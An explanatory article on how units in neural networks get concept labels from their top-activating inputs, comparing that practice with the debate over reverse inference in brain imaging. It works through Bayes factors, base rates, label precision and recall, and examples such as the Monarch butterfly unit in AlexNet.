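# Reverse inference in neuron labeling: from "this unit fires on X" to "this unit represents X"

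## How units in a neural network get their labels

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody decides what any one part of the network is for, so the parts of a finished network have no labels. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior by what happens inside it, and much of its work begins with labeling the parts.

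Researchers usually name a unit in a neural network after the inputs that activate it. If a unit in a language model responds strongly to sentences about Canada and weakly to everything else in a large collection of text, a researcher may call it the Canada neuron and say that it represents Canada. Cognitive neuroscientists similarly infer a mental process from activity in a brain region. They call this reverse inference, and they have debated since the 2000s when it is sound. The same question applies to labels on neural networks, which can cover tens of millions of units at a time.

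### Units, activations and features

A unit is any part of a network that produces one number per input, called its activation. A unit fires when its activation is above zero, or above another threshold the researcher states. The simplest unit is a neuron. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces an activation at every token. A unit can also be a direction. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight, and the weighted sum of the neurons' activations is the direction's activation.

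To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text or images (the corpus) through the network, ranks the inputs by the unit's activation and studies the ones at the top. A label is a short description of what the unit supposedly represents, and most labels are based on these top-activating examples.

A unit's label names a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information identifiable across contexts, and adds that a network may have concepts that people have no word for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that a neuron may cover several concepts and that several neurons may cover the same one.

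Neurons that fire on several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network, to pull these directions apart. It takes the list of activations φ(x) that a layer produces on an input x and works in two steps, which Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write in essence as

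fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(φ(x) − b) + c)ᵢ

φ̂(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In the first step, the SAE computes an activation fᵢ for each of its features. W, b and c are learned parameters, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero. In the second step, it rebuilds the original list by adding up one direction dᵢ per feature, each in proportion to fᵢ. Training favors an accurate reconstruction from few active features. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated have from 4,000 to 128,000 features. Only a handful of features are active at once, fewer than 60 in the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) set out to label in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Each feature has a number, a direction and an activation on every token, but no name, so it needs a label just as a neuron does.

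### From hand inspection to Network Dissection

People first labeled units by hand, mostly in networks that classify images. They looked at the image patches that most activated a unit and judged whether the patches had something in common. One network, trained only to tell kinds of places apart, had a unit that responded to table lamps. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that the field was following the same course as neuroscience, where early work had asked what a single cell explains if it responds to an oriented bar or a face.

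In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judge with a measurement. They merged five image collections into one, called Broden, in which annotations mark where each of about 1,200 concepts appears, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colors and textures to objects and whole scenes. They ran these images through a network and kept, for each unit, the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then scored the unit on every concept by dividing the area shared by those regions and the concept's marked regions by the total area the two covered. A unit that scored above 0.04 for some concept counted as a detector of it, and the highest-scoring concept became the unit's label.

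In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters found 71 percent of these automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91 percent of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The automatic labels did worse partly because they had to come from Broden's fixed vocabulary. One unit that a person had described with "horizontal lines" was automatically labeled "crosswalk".

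Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They rotated a layer's activations at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The rotation preserved the layer's information, so the labels depended on something particular to the neurons in that network.

### The pipeline of Bills et al.

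A language model can write labels in free text, which removes the need for a fixed vocabulary and most of the human labor. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps.

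1. Collect excerpts. The researchers run text through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation at each token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, the text consisted of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's own training data, and the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token went forward.
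2. Write a label. GPT-4 receives those excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Simulate. GPT-4 now receives the label and some excerpts, without the activations, and has to predict the activation at each token. The prediction is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives to each.
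4. Correlate. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation.

Accounts of the first step differ. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes giving GPT-4 the top 20 of 50,000 excerpts, rather than the top five of 60,000. In both accounts, GPT-4 writes the label from a tiny and extreme sample of the neuron's behavior.

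As an invented example, suppose the label is "color words" and the excerpt is "the red car stopped". GPT-4 predicts activations of 0, 9, 0, 0 for the four words, and the real activations are 0, 7, 1, 0. The score is the correlation between the two lists, which is 0.99. Predicting 9 instead of 7 doesn't lower the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the activations and not on their absolute size.

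A neuron fires so rarely that a purely random sample of excerpts may contain no firing at all, so the researchers scored each label on a mixture of random excerpts and ones where the neuron fires most strongly. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that the mixture was ten excerpts per neuron, five of each kind. The random excerpts are included to penalize a label so broad that it predicts firing everywhere.

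Bills and colleagues had a second, more demanding measure, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It measures how far the network's predictions shift when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones while the network is running, compared with the shift when the neuron is held at its average. Because this score takes a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

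GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 of these neurons each, which makes 307,200 labels. Most are poor by the pipeline's own measure. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average simulation score as 0.151, and scores fell in the deeper layers. OpenAI's published summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, or about 0.3 percent of the total. Huang and colleagues drew their own sample and found about 1,700 such neurons, or nearly 0.6 percent. By either count, fewer than 1 percent of neurons have a label that accounts for most of their strongest activations, and OpenAI adds that most of those neurons are not very interesting.

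The low scores do not seem to come from the prompt. Lee and colleagues tried four other ways of presenting the excerpts to GPT-4, and on randomly chosen neurons the average score stayed between 0.119 and 0.124, against 0.121 for the original format. People wrote somewhat better labels than GPT-4, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data of Bills and colleagues, notes that human labels also scored low. Many neurons may have no short description.

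### Who makes and uses labels in 2026

Later pipelines follow the same steps of collecting, labeling and scoring, but differ in the details. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, labeled all 458,752 neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, at about five cents each. They had a model write 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. On a sample of 100 neurons, the winning labels averaged 0.61, while a human expert's labels averaged 0.55. Choi and colleagues trained a special model to do the simulating, so these scores are not comparable with the 0.151 of Bills and colleagues. With an ordinary model as the simulator, Choi and colleagues' labels averaged 0.38.

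Delphi is an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI for labeling SAE features. In the version that Paulo and colleagues describe, a model writes each label after seeing 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, on which the feature fires. The excerpts are drawn from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues found that top-activating examples alone give specific labels that miss much of what the feature does, while an even spread across the range can give labels too broad to mean much. In one of their scoring tests, called detection, a second model gets the label and a set of excerpts and has to pick out those on which the feature fires. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

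Most people who look up a label do so on Neuronpedia, or on a site that draws on it.

Neuronpedia is a public directory of units and their labels, created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. It began by collecting explanations of neurons from volunteers and later turned to SAE features (*Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*). Lin released the code in March 2025 (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin 2025). By 2026 the site offered a search over 50 million units and more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, with releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and many others. A user can type a phrase, find the units whose labels are closest to it in meaning, and then increase one unit's activation to see how the model's output changes. Because the search relies on labels, wrong labels cause it to return irrelevant units and miss relevant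 ones.

Researchers use labels for analysis as well as browsing. Zhang and Wang list three uses of SAE features: tracing an output back to the features that contributed to it, mapping the circuits that features form, and intervention, which means changing a unit's activation and observing the effect on the output. In each case, labels make the results readable. Companies also use labels. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes an automatic labeling pipeline for features of Llama 3 and a method for steering the model with those features. Transluce built a tool that lets users find groups of neurons by their labels and edit the model's behavior through those neurons.

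### From "fires on X" to "represents X"

The reasoning behind a label has a simple form:

1. In some corpus, the inputs on which unit u has its highest activations contain concept X.
2. A label that names X predicts, to some degree, the activations of u on other inputs from that corpus.
3. Therefore u represents X.

When u fires on a new input, people who use the label then conclude that X is present, either in the input or in the network's processing of it. This is reverse inference, from activation to concept. Its strength is P(concept | active), the probability that the concept is present given that the unit is active. Forward inference runs from concept to activation, and its strength is P(active | concept). Bayes' theorem relates the two probabilities, which can differ widely. Choi and colleagues saw this difference in practice when neurons labeled "bible" fired on text that had nothing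 to do with the Bible.

Premises 1 and 2 do not entail the conclusion, and how much is missing depends on what "represents" means.

Labeling a unit "X" may mean that the unit detects X. Huang and colleagues define this strictly, requiring the unit to fire on all inputs that fit the label and on no others. Researchers can test this by observation alone.

A weaker reading is that the unit carries information about X, so knowing its activation changes the probability that X is present. For example, a neuron that fires on half of all mentions of Canada, and also on ice hockey, carries information about Canada but detects it badly. If a label's simulation score is reliably above zero, this weaker reading almost always holds on the corpus the label came from.

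People may also mean that the network uses the unit as a sign of X, so that later layers respond to the activation and the output depends on it in a way that makes sense if it stands for X. Observing activations cannot establish this. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. Its top-activating examples would look the same whether the network used it to capitalize the next word, to count sentences, or not at all. A researcher has to intervene to tell these cases apart.

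A map of feature labels can at best show what the features respond to, but it is easy to read it as showing what the model uses them for. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, mapped 16,384 labeled features of a Gemma model and introduced the map as an answer to the question of which features the model uses to reason.

Scientists who study brains haven't settled when to use "represents" either. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) surveyed 736 researchers, showing them invented recordings of a brain's response to faces and asking which descriptions they would accept. Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain area responded to faces or carried information about them, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented faces. Evidence that the area fed into a wider network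 for recognizing faces made no detectable difference to their use of "represents". Philosophers tend to set stricter criteria. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) gives four, and correlation with the object is only the first.

### Label precision and label recall

Two proportions measure how well a label fits a unit on a given set of inputs. Label precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that make the unit fire. Label recall is the share of the unit's firings that fit the label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 excerpts mention Canada, and a unit labeled "Canada" fires on 80 of those and on 120 others. Its label precision is 80 out of 100, or 0.8, and its label recall is 80 out of 200, or 0.4. Someone who concludes from the unit's firing that an excerpt mentions Canada will be wrong 60% of the time.

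The names of the two proportions follow Huang and colleagues, who treat the label as a classifier that predicts when the unit will fire. Other papers treat the unit as the classifier and measure how well it picks out the concept, which swaps the two names.

| Proportion | Strength of | Label as classifier | Unit as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(active \| concept) | forward inference | precision | recall |
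| P(concept \| active) | reverse inference | recall | precision |

A reported "precision of 0.9" can therefore mean either that the unit rarely misses the concept or that it rarely fires on anything else. Network Dissection treats the unit as the classifier and combines both proportions in its overlap score. If p is the proportion of the unit's active pixels that show the concept, and r is the proportion of the concept's pixels where the unit is active, the overlap is 1/(1/p + 1/r − 1). A unit reaches the threshold of 0.04 when both are about 0.08, so it can be labeled "lamp" even though about twelve of every thirteen pixels in its active regions show something else.

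Both proportions also depend on where the inputs come from. An out-of-distribution test checks a label on inputs of a different kind from those used to produce it. For a label based on English web pages, Polish sentences and computer code are out-of-distribution, even if the network was trained on plenty of both. OpenAI warned from the start that high-scoring labels might do very poorly on such inputs, because they describe only a correlation. Whether a unit has any examples to label can also depend on the corpus. In one SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of the features never fired on 10 million tokens of one web corpus, while only 1 percent never fired on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

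## Activation as weak evidence: the selectivity critique

Cognitive neuroscientists encountered the problem of reverse inference in brain imaging studies. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity across the brain while a person does a task. Because the experimenter chooses the task, an fMRI study gives direct evidence for forward inference, such as which regions become active when people read or feel pain. Researchers then began to reason backwards, from activity in a region to the mental process that produced it.

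### A three-step pattern in brain-imaging papers

Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called the practice an epidemic. Anyone who opens a few fMRI papers at the discussion section, he wrote, will soon meet an argument of this form:

1. In the present study, brain region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
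3. Therefore, people doing task A use process X.

Two of Poldrack's examples concern reward. One team scanned people playing an economic game in which they could punish players who had defected. Effective punishment came with activity in the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure, and the team concluded that punishing defectors is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats during pup suckling than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Both teams inferred reward from where the activity occurred. Poldrack added that nearly every neuroimaging paper, including his own, used similar reasoning to explain activity that nobody had predicted.

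As a deduction, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. It infers "X" from "if X, then Z" and "Z", even though other things could also produce Z. It would be valid only if region Z were active if and only if people used process X. Henson (2006) likewise held, in the companion paper *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, that an unambiguous reverse inference needs a one-to-one mapping between regions and processes.

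Henson preferred to use brain scans without assigning functions to regions. Psychologists disagreed about whether remembering the moment one saw a word and merely finding the word familiar use one kind of memory or two. Henson and his colleagues found one region that was more active for remembering and another, in the right frontal lobe, that was more active for familiarity. This difference supports the view that there are two kinds of memory, whatever either region does. A second experiment then suggested that the frontal region responded to low confidence in a decision, so calling it the familiarity region would have been a mistake.

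Scientists constantly reason from an effect to its likely cause, and Poldrack accepted that this helps them discover mechanisms, despite the fallacy. His case rested on how much a given activation should change a researcher's mind, which is a question about probabilities.

### What Bayes' theorem adds

Bayes' theorem gives the strength of a reverse inference in terms of the forward one:

P(X | active) = P(active | X) · P(X) / [P(active | X) · P(X) + P(active | not X) · P(not X)]

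P(X) is the prior, the probability of X before anyone looks at the activation. Poldrack illustrated the theorem with the weather. Suppose that it rains on 20 percent of days and that 30 percent of days are cloudy, including every rainy day. A cloudy day then has only a 67 percent chance of rain (20/30), even though rain always comes with clouds.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p):

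odds of X after seeing the activation = Bayes factor × odds of X before

Bayes factor = P(active | X) / P(active | not X)

The Bayes factor measures selectivity. A factor of 1 means that the activation is no evidence for or against X. Following the statistician Harold Jeffreys, Poldrack treats a factor between 1 and 3 as weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 as moderate, and one above 10 as strong.

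To estimate a number from real data, Poldrack studied Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe long associated with language. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed both the sounds and the meanings of words. Then he counted how many of the comparisons reported activity inside the cube.

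| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1 percent) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5 percent). The Bayes factor is the ratio of these percentages, about 2.3. If a researcher initially thinks a task is as likely to involve language as not, activity in the region raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69. If the researcher starts from a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, the same activity raises the odds to about 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20.

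The second case is closer to how researchers use reverse inference. They mostly use it when the task was not designed to engage the process in question, so the prior is low. Their conclusion is then probably false, even though the evidence supports it.

These figures are rough. BrainMap covered only part of the literature, and Poldrack listed the biases in what gets into such a database as an open question. Henson's paper also points out that a region may have been active even if it missed the threshold for statistical significance. The 703 language comparisons without activity in the cube therefore probably include some where the scanner missed it, as do the non-language comparisons without activity. Still, the direction of the result is hard to explain away, because more than half of the comparisons that activated this region, one of the best-known language regions in the brain, did not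 involve language.

### Smaller regions and better categories

Selectivity depended on how large a region Poldrack drew. He repeated the count with cubes of four sizes around the same point.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language, from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 |

A large region includes tissue with different functions, so more kinds of task activate some part of it. Activation in even the smallest cube in the table gives only moderate evidence. The part of the frontal gyrus that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, which puts it towards the weak end of the table.

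Poldrack was more worried about the other half of the inference, the list of mental processes. BrainMap sorted cognition into broad categories such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning, with a few subdivisions. Researchers usually want to infer much more specific processes, and he doubted that such broad categories matched how the mind is really organized. He called for a detailed, agreed list of mental processes, like the one biologists had built for gene functions.

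The coarse categories also make a low Bayes factor ambiguous, because the region may do many things or may do one thing that the database has no category for. Suppose the region in the cube puts elements in order, whether they are words, notes or movements. It would be active in many language tasks and many other tasks, so it would look unselective for language even though it was highly selective for ordering.

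Poldrack saw greater selectivity and a higher prior probability that the mental process is engaged as two ways to strengthen a reverse inference. Experimenters cannot control selectivity, but they can estimate it, and it might improve if they looked at sets of connected regions. A study of moral dilemmas shows how other evidence could raise the prior. The researchers inferred from brain activity that personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion more than impersonal ones. They also found that people who judged the harmful act appropriate took longer to answer than those who judged it inappropriate, but only in the personal dilemmas, which they attributed to emotional conflict. If that explanation is right, the response times made emotion likely even without the scans.

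He concluded that reverse inference is an imperfect tool, best used to suggest hypotheses for later experiments. Other neuroscientists replied that he had been too pessimistic. NeuroSynth, a much larger database, later made it routine to produce estimates like his.

### "You Love Your iPhone. Literally."

On October 1, 2011, the *New York Times* printed an opinion piece by Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant. He had worked with MindSign Neuromarketing to scan eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched an iPhone ring and vibrate. The scans showed a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, which Lindstrom said was associated with love and compassion. He concluded that his subjects were not addicted to their phones but loved them.

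In a letter to the *New York Times*, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists pointed out that the insular cortex is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is associated with negative emotions more often than positive ones. The *Times* printed a shortened version, and Poldrack (2011) posted the full text as *NYT Letter to the Editor*.

The first of these figures puts a ceiling on what the scans could show. Since P(active | X) can't exceed 1, Bayes' theorem gives

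P(X | active) ≤ P(X) / P(active)

If the insula is active a third of the time, its activity can at most triple the probability of any mental state, even one that always activates it. Someone who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the subjects loved their phones could go no higher than 3 percent. In the lecture slides *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack reports a lower rate, with some points in the insula active in up to 20 percent of studies. At 20 percent, activity could raise the probability to at most five times the prior, or 5 percent in this example, which is still too low to conclude that the subjects loved their phones.

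Yarkoni, in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, offered a more ordinary explanation. Almost any sudden picture or sound draws attention, and the insula seems to be heavily involved in attending to things that stand out. He would be surprised if any picture or sound failed to activate it. He also complained that Lindstrom had apparently not published the study, so nobody could check it.

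The same newspaper had carried a similar article in November 2007, about voters looking at pictures of presidential candidates. Its writers interpreted insula activity as disgust at John Edwards, and seventeen neuroscientists, including Poldrack, protested. So writers had interpreted insula activity as disgust when the picture showed a disliked politician and as love when it showed a phone. The activation alone could not distinguish the two emotions, so in each case the writers had to infer the emotion from something else.

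### The same arithmetic for a network unit

A unit in a neural network can be far more selective than a cube of brain tissue. Suppose a unit fires on 90 percent of the inputs that contain concept X and on 0.1 percent of those that do not. Its firing then has a Bayes factor of 900 in favor of X, well beyond what Jeffreys called strong evidence. But the probability that X is present when the unit fires also depends on how common X is. The table shows this for a million inputs, with X occurring once in 10,000 inputs or once in 100.

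| | X in 1 of 10,000 inputs | X in 1 of 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with X | 100 | 10,000 |
| Unit fires, X present | 90 | 9,000 |
| Unit fires, X absent | about 1,000 | 990 |
| P(X \| active) | about 8% | about 90% |

The same unit appears in both columns, with a label precision, P(active | X), of 0.9, but its label recall, P(X | active), rises from 0.08 in the first to 0.90 in the second. A researcher who labels the unit on the second corpus and then relies on that label in the first will be wrong about eleven out of every twelve times the unit fires. When this unit fires, X is more likely to be present than absent only if X occurs in more than about one in 900 inputs.

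Rare concepts are typical for sparse autoencoders. If an SAE has 120,000 features and 60 of them are active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 2,000. For a concept that rare, the concept would be present only 31 percent of the time when the unit in the table fires.

Real units can be much worse. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) measured the selectivity of units in AlexNet, the image classifier that Bau and colleagues had dissected, using 721,536 photographs that the network had sorted correctly into 1,000 classes. For one unit, 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed Monarch butterflies. This unit counts as a butterfly detector by a criterion from earlier work, which requires 75 percent of the top 60 photographs to show the same thing.

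But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, and only those 59 were in the top 60. If the unit counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, it fires on 1,169 of the Monarchs but also on about 120,000 other photographs.

| Unit counts as firing when activation is | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|
| in the top 60 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| above zero | 0.94 | 0.01 |

Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown visual features that are more common in Monarchs than in other things. If so, the case is like that of the invented ordering region, because the unit may be selective for something that has no label among the 1,000 classes.

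They also chose, for each unit, the class and threshold that best separated that class from all the others. Even then, for every unit they examined, at least 96 percent of the images above the threshold belonged to other classes. They concluded that such networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

Part of that result comes from the collection, which has 1,000 classes, so every class is rare. At a threshold of zero, the butterfly unit has a Bayes factor of about 5.6, so if half the photographs had shown Monarchs, about 85 percent of the photographs that made it fire would have been of Monarchs. The rest of the result comes from the units themselves. At the high threshold, the butterfly unit misses 95 percent of butterflies, however many the collection contains.

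### Where the comparison with brains holds and where it fails

Both fields have the difficulty that Poldrack identified, since brain regions and polysemantic units alike respond to more than one thing.

However, the two fields start from different evidence. A brain-imaging researcher sets the task, learns P(active | X) from it and wants P(X | active). Someone who labels a unit from its top-activating examples sees P(X | active) directly, though only for the highest activations and only in one corpus. The labeler is therefore not quite affirming the consequent, but makes a mistake later by applying the label to ordinary activations, as with the butterfly unit, or to a corpus where X is rarer.

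Most of the other differences, listed in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), favor the people who study networks. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, with a limited number of stimuli. In a network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to exactly the same neurons the next day. The researcher can also read the strength of every connection and easily switch off any neuron. Other laboratories can study the identical network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons.

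As a result, a researcher can measure every term in Bayes' theorem for a unit. Poldrack had to estimate P(active | not X) from whatever experiments others had run. If a unit fires on 0.1 percent of inputs without X, 100,000 such inputs will produce about 100 firings, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth. The researcher can also find the base rate of X by counting, and can recompute P(X | active) for any other corpus whose base rate is known.

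A person or a model still has to decide which inputs contain X, and X may be more or less common in the corpus than in what users later type. Measurement also misses any concept that nobody thought to test. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* gives the example of a neuron that seems to detect dog heads. It might instead respond to an ear, an eye, the way fur parts, or something that tends to appear alongside dogs. Researchers don't know everything a neuron might do.

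The essay's remedy is to start from random noise and have a program change the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. A complete dog head would count against the idea that the neuron needs only an eye. This method works less well on ordinary units than the example suggests. Gale and colleagues made such images for units in two hidden layers of AlexNet and asked volunteers whether they showed a common object. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for fewer than 5 percent of the units. Even for those units, the object people named matched the class of the most strongly activating photograph only 34 percent of the time in one layer and 23 percent in the other.

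The comparison between brains and networks entered AI research in several ways. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019), which compared language models with recordings of brain activity, warned machine-learning readers about reverse inference and cited Poldrack. The warning was about assigning functions to brain regions, which the paper accepted only if earlier work had established what a region does in a similar task or the same experiment showed the link. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a layer's activations, is essentially the same technique as one that neuroscientists already used on brain scans. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists reverse inference among the problems in brain imaging that AI researchers should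 learn from.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They argue that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscience has already spent decades on, and they cite Poldrack on how hard it is to infer function from recordings. One of their cautionary examples is the effort to map the brain's wiring in fine detail in the hope of revealing its organization. They say it disappointed partly because neural parts rarely correspond one-to-one with functions, and partly because researchers who claim to start without a theory still choose what to record and which functions to look for. Anyone who picks the units and corpus for an automatic labeling pipeline makes the same choices.

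Vilas and colleagues recommend what the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. Researchers should ask how likely their method would be to show that a proposed mechanism is absent if it were. They should also compare the proposal with rival explanations and check that its predictions differ from those for an untrained network. For a label, this means looking for inputs that lack X but still make the unit fire. There is one such input among the top 60 photographs for the butterfly unit and about 120,000 in the rest of the collection.

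## Activation as comparative evidence: the defense of reverse inference

The selectivity critique compares the presence of a concept with its absence, which covers everything else that a brain region or unit might respond to. In that comparison, activity in a region with many functions is weak evidence for any one of them. But researchers often ask a narrower question, such as which of two explanations fits an experiment better. A region that responds to many things can still help answer that question if one explanation predicts activity there and the other does not.

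### A named rival in place of everything else

The philosopher Edouard Machery built a defense of reverse inference on this point in 2014. He analyzed it in terms of likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and for a likelihoodist, evidence favors whichever of two hypotheses has the higher likelihood. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, describe the proposal as replacing selectivity with diagnosticity:

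diagnosticity = P(active | X) / P(active | Y)

Here Y is a specific rival to X, and it replaces "not X" in the Bayes factor. Suppose a region is active in 60 percent of tasks that involve fear, in 50 percent of tasks that do not, and in 15 percent of tasks that involve following rules. Its selectivity for fear is only 1.2, so its activity is nearly worthless as evidence of fear. But if the choice is between fear and rule-following, the ratio is 4, and activity is moderate evidence for fear.

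The comparison needs no prior probability. A researcher who has no idea how likely fear was before the scan can still report that the activity favors fear over rule-following by four to one, but can't say how likely fear is afterwards. Surprise might activate the same region just as often as fear does, in which case the scan doesn't change the odds between fear and surprise. Both original hypotheses may be wrong. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* notes the same limit on Henson's method of using brain scans to choose between theories.

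Machery considered and rejected the objection that neuroscientists have no interest in merely comparative conclusions. Some of the best-known imaging studies were designed to compare two theories. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013) examine two such studies in *There and Up Again*.

One example is Joshua Greene and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, which Poldrack also discussed. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. A rule theory attributes the difference to a conflict between two abstract rules: save the most lives, and never use a person merely as a means. An emotion theory holds that the thought of pushing someone triggers a negative emotion, which blocks the calculation of how many lives would be saved. Both theories predict the same answers, so we cannot use the answers to choose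 between them.

The emotion theory predicts that the footbridge case will produce extra activity in brain regions linked to negative emotion, while the rule theory predicts extra activity in regions linked to abstract reasoning. Greene and colleagues found more activity in the amygdala and other emotion-related regions for cases like the footbridge, and more in a region linked to working memory and cognitive control for cases like the switch.

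How strongly this favors the emotion theory depends on how probable emotional activity would be under the rule theory. Someone could follow a rule against pushing people and also feel bad about the idea. If the activity is certain under the emotion theory and has a probability of 0.9 under the rule theory, observing it favors the emotion theory by a factor of only about 1.1. The failure to find extra activity in reasoning regions is harder to explain under the rule theory, as is the behavioral evidence that Del Pinal and Nathan cite. People were more willing to push after being put in a good mood, and so were patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotions but spared their reasoning.

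Their other case is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. In a classic experiment, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while people choosing between the mug and cash valued it at $3.12. Owners may see more good in the mug, or they may dislike losing it. Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned people as they bought and sold goods such as iPods. If owned goods looked better, they expected more activity in the nucleus accumbens, which tracks attraction to products, and if giving them up was distressing, they expected more in the insula. They found the insula activity, and it was greater in people with a larger endowment effect.

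The insula is active in up to a third of imaging studies, and Del Pinal and Nathan admit that it is an especially problematic region for reverse inference. On the comparative view, insula activity can still count as evidence despite the region's many functions, but the experimenter has to show that the rival theory predicts less of it and that no third explanation predicts as much. Critics are not persuaded that even the moral-dilemma study showed this. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, repeats the philosopher Colin Klein's verdict that the scans are "an extremely weak test" of the theory because the regions serve so many processes.

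### Selectivity within a task

Counting every experiment in a database, as Poldrack did for Broca's area, may make a region look less selective than it is in the experiment at hand. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed to make every term in Bayes' theorem conditional on the task:

P(X | active, task) = P(active | X, task) · P(X | task) / P(active | task)

His example is the left fusiform gyrus, which responds both when people recognize written words and when they see faces. Across all experiments, activity there is ambiguous. If the person in the scanner is reading words and sees no faces, the face-related function can be ruled out, and the activity becomes much better evidence of word recognition.

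Del Pinal and Nathan apply the same reasoning to the amygdala, which responds to fear but also to strong odors, sexual images, faces and sharp contours. These other triggers don't differ between the footbridge and switch cases, so they can't explain why the amygdala was more active in the footbridge case. Novelty is harder to exclude, since people may find using a person to stop a trolley stranger than flipping a switch. Experimenters can control for this by varying how novel the cases are.

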